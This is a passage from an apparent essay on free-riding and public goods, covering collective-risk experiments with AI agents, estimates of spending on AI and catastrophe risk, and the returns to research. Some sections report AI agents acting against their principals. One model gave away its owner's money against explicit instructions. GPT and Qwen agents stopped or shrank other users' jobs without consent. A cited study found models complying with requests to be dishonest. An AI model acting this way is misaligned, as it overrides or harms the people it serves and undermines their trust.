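This depends on everyone knowing the target. Suppose the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 160, and the pool stands at 120 after equal contributions. One more unit reduces the chance of missing the target by 1/80. At 90% risk, that reduction is worth about 0.23 units to the player who contributes and 1.35 to the six players combined. Keeping the unit is worth 0.55 to its owner, because there is a 45% chance of losing it anyway. The group would therefore gain if players contributed more, but no single player gains by doing so, which is an ordinary free-rider problem.

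The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in 2012. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even if they were unsure how bad it would be, but cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know the threshold. Existential security looks more like the second case, since nobody knows how much prevention is enough.

### Letting software contribute

In all the experiments above, people made their own choices. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) had participants choose one of five programs to play the collective-risk game for them. Three programs always contributed a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4 units), and two adjusted to what the group was doing. Participants saw the programs labelled with letters instead of names such as "reciprocal", and watched the game unfold after choosing.

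Groups that delegated reached the target more often than groups whose members played for themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes the same benefit in other public goods experiments and suggests a reason for it. Participants who could revise their program's strategy between games still aimed for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people in the original game. People who play each round themselves can give up after a disappointing start, but choosing a program commits them to a plan for all ten rounds.

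These experiments are the closest here to the situation of owners with aligned AI, because the program does what a person selected it to do and any generosity comes from that person. However, four of the five programs on offer contributed something, which may have encouraged people to contribute. The gains were also very unequal, which may be why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves.

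### AI agents without a stated goal

A language model can read the rules of a game and choose for itself without being given a menu. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, an agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. The prompts explained the rules but did not give the agents a goal.

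Older models that answer without a long chain of reasoning contributed a lot. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people averaged in a similar earlier experiment, and GPT-4o averaged 13.7. Reasoning models mostly contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer in 69% of its choices. Every model used rewards more than punishment, whereas people in the earlier experiment did the opposite.

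The paper's title overstates these results. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, cooperated more at higher reasoning settings, contributing 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. There was also only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at the high setting.

Later work with more models suggests that the developer and the model's generation matter at least as much. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next but rose across Google's. The size of the range is hard to interpret because the most advanced models faced only scripted opponents, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Still, a firm that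 replaced its agent with a newer version could get one that contributes much more or much less.

Bin Tareaf ran twelve small open models through several games, including the four-player public goods game in the worked example. Eight of the eleven with enough data matched people's first-round contributions, but only one reproduced the decline in people's contributions over later rounds, and seven ended up contributing more than they had at the start. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. An owner's interests do not depend on the order in which actions are listed, so a model that responds this strongly to the order is not faithfully pursuing them.

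### AI agents told to look after themselves

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly told newer models to maximise their own points. The games included a three-player public goods game in which each player gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (both with and without reasoning) and a smaller Qwen model almost always defected when they played a game only once. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in the other games but free-rode in about 80% of its public goods choices.

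That result fits the theory well, though it partly reflects the prompt's instructions. Huynh and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction by running the collective-risk game with groups of six copies of a model. Some prompts described the game in neutral words, and others added that the only thing that mattered to the player was its own final cash payoff. The numbers below are average contributions out of 40 units.

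| | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, own cash only | 10% risk, own cash only | 90% risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Equal shares of the best group outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

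Four of the five models contributed heavily at zero risk, even though the money protected nobody, until the prompt stated a goal. Stating the goal removed most of this waste in three of the four, but it did not make most of the models take the size of the risk into account. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed a full fair share at 10% risk, where contributing nothing would have left each player with 36 units on average instead of 20.

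They could apparently work this out. When asked separately, under a prompt without the stated goal, these two models and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified which strategy paid more at each risk level, but their contributions hardly changed. Extreme caution might explain contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

In groups of mixed models, one member's shortfall could make the group miss its target if the others contributed only their fair share. Qwen3-235B often contributed 2 units per round and then nothing in the last round. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, only 11 of 30 groups did. Groups that contributed more than they needed to could make up the shortfall.

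### One agent per user or one for everyone

These games are simple enough to solve on paper. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents more realistic work. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where several users need the same limited resource:

- researchers share a budget for AI computation
- programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline
- urgent patients compete for appointments at a full clinic
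- friends or travellers share a food order or a booking

In each scenario, they compared a single *coordinator* that served every user with a team of agents, one for each user. In the main comparison, the team's agents could message each other. They tested up to five models per setting: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

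The table gives results for the two Claude models. Results for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable value, and results for the clinic are the percentage of urgent patients handled successfully.

| | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
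| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The gap varied a lot in the other settings. When patients gave the clinic all their information in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded 93% of the time and its coordinator 97%. The team's rate fell to 57% and the coordinator's to 93% when the information came in over several calls.

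This inactivity differs from free-riding, although it also became more common as the computing teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents did something during the game, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. Free-riding is supposed to benefit the free-rider's owner, but an agent that does nothing also leaves its own user's jobs undone, and these agents' users mostly lost along with everyone else. The computing budget is also a common-pool resource, not a public good.

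The remedies also suggest that poor coordination caused most of the problems. In the booking setting, agents often checked out before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read them, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without the change. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the computing setting, teams of four and eight overtook the coordinator when they had a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value.

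The computing teams did lack one thing that resembles a public good, a ranking of which jobs mattered most. Everyone would have benefited from it, but no agent took on the work. A lead solves this if the users accept its ranking. Rival firms or states may not accept it, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own will not always have a lead.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per game, while Opus 5 never did. Games with such interference usually had better total results, though a user whose job was stopped could still be worse off.

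### Whose interest a cooperative agent serves

The theory concerns agents that faithfully pursue an owner's interest, but many of these prompts didn't give the agent an owner or a goal. When such an agent contributes a lot, we learn how the model tends to behave under that one prompt. We can treat the contribution as evidence about owners only if we know what they would have wanted.

In the worked example with four players, contributing a token costs the owner 0.6 tokens and gives the other three players 1.2 between them. An owner who values a token for somebody else at more than half a token of its own would want its agent to contribute. If the owner cares less than that about the others, an agent that contributes is giving away the owner's money. People's behaviour suggests that many owners would want to give something, at least while others do, so an agent that always free-rides could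 also misrepresent its owner.

In the collective-risk game, contributions at 90% risk are easier to defend than contributions at zero risk, because contributing a fair share is in a player's own interest if the others do the same. At zero risk, contributions benefit nobody, so Grok 4.20 went against its instructions without helping anyone else when it gave away 36.7 of its 40 units after it was told that only its own cash mattered.

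If all agents overrode their selfish owners and paid for public goods, the owners might all end up richer, as the ten owners did when they paid for protection against a pandemic. But each owner would gain by switching to an agent that free-rides. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually move to whichever model earns the most. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the more cooperative models fell out of use, and average earnings dropped from 7% of the possible gains from cooperation to 2%.

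Huynh and colleagues found that the result of such switching depends on whether there are other groups for comparison. When the whole population played in a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, groups formed this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In larger populations with many groups, selection at that risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its fair share. All owners belong to a single group when the public good is a stable climate or protection from extinction.

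Owners who want an agent that free-rides may not need to switch to a different one. Affonso cites a study by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with requests to behave dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, while human agents complied 42% of the time. Free-riding is usually legal and requires no lie, so models would probably comply even more readily with an instruction to free-ride.

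## Existential security: what it is worth and who would pay for it

The earlier worked example about avoiding catastrophe used invented numbers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to estimate real ones. He asks how much of its income a society should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely if its members are selfish and put no value on future generations.

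### What a whole society should spend

Jones imagines one representative person who stands for everybody. This person has an income y, spends x of it on *mitigation* (anything that lowers the risk) and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of some years. With probability δ(x) it kills everyone, and otherwise people get the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

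u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u is the utility of consuming now and β discounts the future. The best choice satisfies the *first-order condition*

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one unit less. The right side is the fall in risk from spending that unit on mitigation, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more. Jones rearranges the condition into

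s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to mitigation. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones uses 0.01 as a cautious guess. He sets the risk at 1%. For the value of life, he takes the $10 million that US agencies use when they judge safety rules. (This is not the price of any particular person. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they value a "statistical" life at $10 million.) That is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so

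0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

The calculation is rough because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. In the full model's baseline, the risk is 1%, mitigation can remove at most half of it, and the danger is ten years away. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level in the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

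However, the baseline figure fails a simple check. A 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of surviving it to about 120 times a year's income. Removing all the removable risk is then worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' income and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The equation seems to count ten years of spending as one. If we count all ten, the first unit of mitigation returns only about 0.42 units, and a selfish society should spend nothing.

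The corrected equation gives 15.8% again if the risk is 10% instead of 1%, and 8.3% if the risk is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. His case for heavy spending therefore holds at the risks many researchers report. At the 1% risk he considers conservative, it holds only if mitigation is at least 2.4 times as effective as he assumes.

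The abstract of the later version, a 2025 book chapter, repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, reports the same average of just over 8%. Jones (2026) makes a smaller claim that is easier to defend in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he says that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. Over ten years, that spending would total $1 trillion and pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, assuming 340 million Americans and a value of $7.5 million per life.

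Nobody knows whether spending more on AI safety would reduce the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's work, points out that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse each other of increasing it. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that we can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most mitigation proposals affect both. He also asks whether human extinction is only as bad as the deaths of all the individuals, as Jones's model assumes.

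### The same model with separate owners

In Jones's model, one representative person decides for the whole society, so whoever pays for mitigation also gets all of its benefits. Owners who decide separately would each get only part of the benefits of what they pay for. Jones writes that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, because what AI labs do affects everybody else. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. The natural candidates are national governments, but none of them can keep the benefits of preventing extinction for its own citizens.

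Jones did not calculate what separate owners would do, but his model makes it easy. Take the corrected version with a 10% risk, of which 5 percentage points are removable. A year's income removes half of the removable part, so the first small amount of spending removes it at a rate of ln 2, or 0.693, per year's income. The first unit therefore returns

0.693 × 0.05 × 120 ≈ 4.2

units to society. (Jones's uncorrected baseline gives the same 4.2 at a risk of 1%, as 6.93 × 0.005 × 120.)

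Suppose instead that N owners hold equal shares of the world, and each counts only its own life, which it values at 120 times its yearly income. A unit of mitigation costs its buyer as much as before, but the buyer gets only 1/N of the benefit, so its return is 4.2/N. That return is 1.05 with four owners, which makes mitigation barely worth buying, and 0.84 with five, so nobody pays for any.

| Owners | Return on the first unit to the largest owner | World income spent per year | Risk left |
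|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.2 | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Two equal | 2.1 | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| One with half, the rest very small | 2.1 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Three equal | 1.4 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Four equal | 1.05 | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| Five or more equal | 0.84 or less | 0 | 10% |

The cutoff at five is approximate. Jones uses a rounder formula in places, which would put society's return at 3 instead of 4.2, and then three owners would only break even. The general rule is that an owner pays if its share is larger than 1 divided by society's return, which is about 24% here. If mitigation were ten times as effective, an owner with 2.4% of the world would start to pay.

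The cutoff also depends on the owners' values. If they have the modest concern for one future generation that Jones considers, the value of survival triples, and each of twelve equal owners would still find the first unit worth buying.

### Cheap measures that one country could buy

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary government accounting already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments now spend. They consider a package of measures for the United States that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

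The calculation has four steps:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, it saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

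About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley chose pessimistic values throughout. With values they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about events that have never happened. The estimate also implies that a dollar removes well over ten times as much risk as in Jones's baseline, although the two estimates cover different dangers. This difference largely explains why their case holds at a modest level of risk and his doesn't.

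If Shulman and Thornley are right, free-riding need not prevent the cheapest measures. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, could pay for them alone and gain more than it spent, even counting only the benefits to Americans. Free-riding becomes a problem with more expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley's example is a $1 trillion project that would also reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the same pessimistic assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not fund it alone. Other countries would have to contribute at least $354 billion, and each would prefer that others paid.

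Self-interest also provides little reason to fund measures that mainly help people not yet born, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund these only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them.

If the cheap measures are worth their cost to one country acting alone, free-riding can't fully explain why governments haven't bought them. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gives five reasons for this neglect in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. Free-riding among countries is one. The others are that future people cannot vote or pay for their own survival, that firms and states profit more from powerful technology than from safeguards, that nobody can measure the risks well, and that politicians get little credit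 for preventing disasters. He adds that voters have little reason to study such risks, because one vote changes almost nothing.

Aligned AI would help with some of these. An owner whose AI can easily assess risks does not have to study them, and may notice that it has been passing up safety spending worth more to it than it costs. But better information would not give future people any money to bargain with. Aligned AI could also make the third problem worse. Leigh describes extinction risk as rising with a stock of dangerous capability and falling with a stock of defences. An owner keeps most of the profit from adding to capability but shares the benefit of adding to defences with its rivals, so an AI instructed to increase its user's holdings would tend to favour capability.

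### When the total effort counts

In Jones's model, each unit of protection counts equally, whoever pays for it. Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, points out that the amount of a public good can be the sum of what individuals provide, as in Jones's model, but it can also be the largest or the smallest individual amount. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods in the same way. One state, or a few, can supply a good that needs a single best effort, while a weakest-link good depends on the states that contribute least.

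The benefit of monitoring for new diseases is roughly the sum of everyone's contributions, since each additional city that tests its wastewater makes an early warning more likely. As already described, free-riding makes the total too low and leaves large owners paying most of it. Contributions can also be negative. Chevalier worries that if the United States restrained its own AI development at great cost, countries with more to gain from quick growth might respond by taking greater risks. The American effort would then add less safety than it seemed to, and the owners who undid part of it would profit.

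### When the best effort counts

Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission. A second is useful only as a backup, and a hundred half-built ones are useless. This makes asteroid deflection easier to supply, because a single owner who benefits enough can provide it for everyone without anyone else's help.

Suppose a mission costs 10 units and prevents expected losses of 80 units, spread over owners in proportion to their shares. Any owner with more than an eighth of the world gains by paying for it alone. If the world has two equal owners, each gains 40 from a mission, or 30 if it has to pay, so each prefers that the other pay. If they cannot communicate and behave alike, each launches with a probability of 75%, because a certain gain of 30 is then as good as a 75% chance of 40. There is a 1 in 16 chance that neither launches. With four equal owners, the chance that nobody launches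 rises to about 40%. With more than eight equal owners, none would pay for the mission alone, although it is worth eight times its cost.

Better communication removes much of this danger, since the owners only have to agree on who will provide the good. Choosing in sequence also helps. If the first of two players refuses to pay, the second sees this and does best to provide the good. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people's behaviour strongly matched the theory for all three kinds of good when they chose in sequence, but that they made only partial progress towards the best outcome when they chose simultaneously.

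Spending on asteroids looks about as lopsided as one would expect, with the United States and Europe paying for nearly all of it. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid, and a European probe is following up. Chevalier used this spending to test whether countries value protection from extinction as highly as Jones's figures imply. She estimates that the United States spent $3 billion, on a generous count, and lowered the chance that an asteroid devastates the country over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones would use.

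Chevalier concludes that spending is probably too low even for America's own benefit. She explicitly assumes that further spending would buy as much safety per dollar as the first $3 billion did. This is doubtful for a best-effort good, because once one mission shows that deflection works, the next may add little. In that case, the low price per life would mean that the United States got a bargain, not that it undervalues its citizens. The asteroid case is therefore better evidence about who pays than about whether they pay enough.

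### When the weakest effort counts

Containing a dangerous pathogen is close to the opposite case. In an invented example, nine laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic leak and a tenth has a 10% chance, so the chance of at least one leak is 10.8%. Making the nine careful laboratories perfectly safe would lower it only to 10%, while making the careless one as safe as the others are now would lower it to 1%.

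Existential security depends mostly on the least careful owner, which may have a small stake in the world or not believe in the danger. Carelessness isn't always free-riding. A poor country with a badly equipped laboratory may want to make it safe but be unable to afford it, in which case a gift of equipment solves the problem. But an owner that knows others will pay for its precautions has a reason to neglect them until they do.

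The eradication of smallpox shows how much can depend on one place. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war. The World Health Organization led the campaign but had no power to stop the fighting.

The earlier finding that identical owners can reach the efficient outcome for a weakest-link good assumes that they know one another's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study owners who know only their own costs. There are again several equilibria, but even the best is inefficient. An owner who suspects that someone else finds precautions expensive has less reason to take costly ones itself, because they would be wasted if the other did little.

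Dividing the world among more owners reduces what each is willing to pay for a good that depends on the sum of contributions. With a weakest-link good, the problem is that every additional owner with access to a dangerous technology is another chance for something to go wrong, even if all the existing owners are careful. Jones made this point to Gilson about advanced AI, noting that the Cold War powers managed not to push the red button and asking whether anyone could ensure the same if eight billion people had access to it.

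### AI safety as a mixture of all three

The distinction is useful for AI because "AI safety" includes several kinds of public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives examples of each kind. Common standards for testing AI systems require effort from many countries, because developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are loosest. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended needs only one successful team. Basic monitoring has to exist wherever people develop or deploy dangerous systems, because an unsafe system built in one country can harm all the others.

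Existential security often requires two steps in sequence. Somebody has to invent a safety technique, which depends on the best effort, and then every developer of dangerous systems has to use it, which depends on the weakest. A rich owner can complete the first step alone and still be unprotected if a small rival skips the second. Alignment that works perfectly for its users therefore does not by itself provide existential security, because an obedient AI can help a careless or malicious owner as competently as it helps anyone else.

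A firm may also lose more by sharing a technique than it spent developing it. Research that makes a system more reliable or easier to understand often makes it more capable too, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox." That gives a firm a private reason to do the research, which should reduce underprovision, but also a reason to keep the result secret from competitors. Owners who care about their share of the world would be especially reluctant to publish.

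Blomquist and colleagues worry that if AI safety is treated as a public good for which everyone is responsible, the few firms and states that create most of the danger may escape blame. Developing countries may also suspect that safety rules will slow their growth to solve a problem that others made. Both objections bear on who should pay, though neither shows that AI safety isn't a public good in the economist's sense. An owner who creates a risk and then declines to pay for reducing it does something worse than free-ride on someone else's protection.

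### When a large owner will pay alone

Free-riding may matter less than all this suggests, because one large owner might find protection worth buying whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for the great powers, using Olson's idea of a privileged group. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Scott Barrett likewise argues that asymmetries among countries make public goods easier to provide.

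The reply is strongest for best-effort goods. If one owner's share of the benefit exceeds the cost of the whole project, that owner will pay for it alone and the world gets nearly everything it needs. When the good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, a large owner will pay, but too little. In the table based on Jones's model, an owner of half the world gives up about 13% of its income and leaves a risk of 8.1%, whereas spending by everyone together would have reduced it to 6.7%. For a weakest-link good, an owner's size helps only if the owner can pay for other owners' precautions or compel them to take some, and a payment works only if the recipient values the money more than what it would give up by taking the precautions.

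Even an owner willing to pay for protection will pay only for the kind it prefers. A great power might choose to reduce AI risk by staying far ahead of its rivals, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that such uncoordinated decisions could make a race worse. UN peacekeeping has a milder version of the same problem. The permanent members of the Security Council bear most of the cost and have the most say over which missions go ahead. According to Barrett, this arrangement makes peacekeeping easier to supply, but the more other countries share the costs, the more pressure there is to give them a say in the decisions.

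## Basic research, shared knowledge and a stable climate

Research, shared knowledge and a stable climate are less pure public goods than existential security. A firm can patent a discovery, a website can charge for its archive, and a large country suffers a noticeable part of the damage from its own emissions. How much owners underprovide each good depends on how much of the benefit goes to whoever pays for it, and AI is changing that share.

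### What research returns to its funder and to everyone else

Economists express the benefits of research and development (R&D) as a yearly rate of return. The private return goes to whoever did the research, and the social return also includes gains to competitors, customers and other industries. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated both for US firms. One firm's research helps others that use similar technology, but it can also hurt rivals by taking their customers. To isolate the effect of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. The benefits to other firms outweighed the losses to rivals, and social returns were at least twice private returns. Research by smaller firms benefited others less, because smaller firms tend to work in technological niches.

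Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, instead use figures for the whole economy. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who studied spending on AI risk.) If R&D costs 2.7% of GDP a year and each year's research permanently raises output by 1.8%, the annual return is 1.8 divided by 2.7, or 67%. The method doesn't need to trace individual spillovers, because the growth figure already includes the effects of imitation and wasted duplication. Its weakness is that it credits R&D with all long-run productivity growth.

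In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) identified changes in postwar US government research budgets that were unrelated to the state of the economy, then measured what happened to productivity afterwards. They report a return of 140% to 210% on nondefence research, before allowing for the declining value of old research. They found no measurable effect from defence research within 15 years.

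Those numbers look too high next to the other two, so Fieldhouse and Mertens checked whether all three could be true. They take Bloom and colleagues' social return on private R&D as 55%, which implies a private return of at most about 27%. Private R&D has made up 54% of the US total since 1947. If the social return is 55% on private R&D and 67% on all R&D, it must be 81% on government R&D. Their preferred figure of 171% for nondefence research fits that average if defence research returns about 10%. This arithmetic is rough, and it combines estimates from three different methods, all of which describe the past. Still, any return in this range is far above what most investments earn. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of recent work, also concludes that social returns significantly exceed private ones.

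Free-riding between firms explains why firms do too little research, but not why the US government does, because Fieldhouse and Mertens count only benefits inside the United States. Even so, federal R&D spending has fallen from over 1.8% of GDP in the mid-1960s to 0.75%. They point to budget politics, since research takes years to produce benefits, those benefits are hard to see, and Congress can cut grants faster than it can cut services that voters already use. If a state's AI could show it these returns, the state would have a selfish reason to spend more, as with the cheapest protections against catastrophe. Free-riding between states would affect only further research that is worth its cost to the world but not to the country paying for it.

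### Patents, secrecy and prizes

An inventor who patents a method publishes it and in return may exclude others from using it, usually for about 20 years. A firm can instead keep the method secret. A prize pays the discoverer and leaves everyone free to use the result.

Suppose a new technique costs 25 units to develop and nothing to copy. Ten firms could use it, and it is worth 10 units to the first, 9 to the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. A firm that developed it and kept it secret would spend 25 to gain at most 10, so no firm develops it.

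With a patent, an inventor who has to charge every firm the same price can earn 30, for example by charging 5 to the six firms willing to pay that much. The technique now gets developed, but the other four firms go without it, even though they would have gained 10 units between them and letting them use it would have cost nothing. If development had cost 40, no inventor would have developed the technique, although it would still have been worth its cost. A prize of 40 would solve both problems, but someone has to fund it, and each of the ten firms would prefer that the others did. The sponsor also has to know roughly what the discovery is worth before anyone has made it.

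Real inventors are often in a similar position. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a study of US Department of Energy grants to small firms, which found that the firms captured only 25% to 50% of the value of their research, as measured by patents. They also report that when federal funding for their fields fell sharply, researchers at 22 universities received more private money. These researchers produced more patents, though less cited ones, and fewer publications, especially highly cited ones. A private funder can therefore keep research going while turning it into research the funder can own.

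Secrecy may partly explain why defence research does so little for the wider economy, since classified ideas spread slowly. It can't be the whole explanation, because on average 86% of US defence R&D has gone to developing weapons and other systems rather than to research.

AI could make exclusion less wasteful or less effective. If a patent holder's AI could determine what the technique was worth to each firm, it could charge the first firm close to 10 and the last close to 1, and every firm would get to use it. But a rival's AI might work out a secret method from the finished product, or find a way around the patent. Owners would then share more of their discoveries than they intended and have less reason to pay for the next one.

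### Companies that give away proofs

In 2026 AI companies paid for proofs of famous open problems in mathematics and published them. Pure mathematics ought to be the hardest research to fund privately, because nobody can patent a theorem and anyone can use a published proof for free. On September 8, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a September 2026 report in Live Science. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

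The $1 million prize for solving Navier–Stokes is very unlikely to have been the main reason for the search. The agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, so the search cost more than the prize if each agent cost more than about $1.14 an hour to run, not counting the cost of building the model.

OpenAI probably gained more from benefits it could keep to itself. A proof that experts had sought for decades is good advertising, and customers have reason to believe it because a computer can check the proof. It also helps to attract researchers who want to work with the best tools. An open problem is also an unusually clean test of a model, because the model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had found. Most of these benefits require publication, because a secret proof would not impress customers or researchers. Publishing the proof does not reveal what the company learned about making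 models that find proofs, and that knowledge is worth more to its competitors than the theorem.

The argument over credit fits this explanation. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the companies just wanted the world to have the theorem, it would matter much less who proved it first.

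Reputation here is one of Olson's selective incentives, a private reward that only contributors get. But it rewards only research that people notice, and plenty of useful research goes unnoticed. Few customers will choose a model because its maker repeated other people's experiments, corrected errors in a chemical database or reported that a promising drug had no effect. Reputation can also attract too much effort to one problem, because several companies may race to solve it when one proof would be enough.

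Unglamorous research may do better because, once a company has built a model that can solve a famous problem, running it on a thousand obscure ones is comparatively cheap. Anyone who needs an answer enough can pay for the run, but this does less for work whose benefits are spread thinly over millions of people.

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are more hopeful about such work in the long run. They argue that science is unusual because almost all its benefits go to people other than the discoverer, and that a larger population makes this an advantage. A discovery that costs $1 billion costs each person a dollar if a billion people split the bill and a cent if a hundred billion do. More people also benefit, so more discoveries become worth making.

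Goldstein and Salib are right about what a society can afford, but a cost of one cent each does not ensure that anyone will pay. If the discovery is worth $5 to each person, it is worth $5 billion to the smaller population and $500 billion to the larger one, yet no one in either population would fund it alone. The loss from leaving it undone is a hundred times greater in the larger population. Goldstein and Salib accept that some research will still need subsidies, patents or prizes. They also suggest that people who live for a very long time would invest more in technology because they would live to enjoy the growth. That is plausible for owners large enough to fund research themselves, but small owners can keep free-riding however long they live.

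### Knowledge that people used to leave behind

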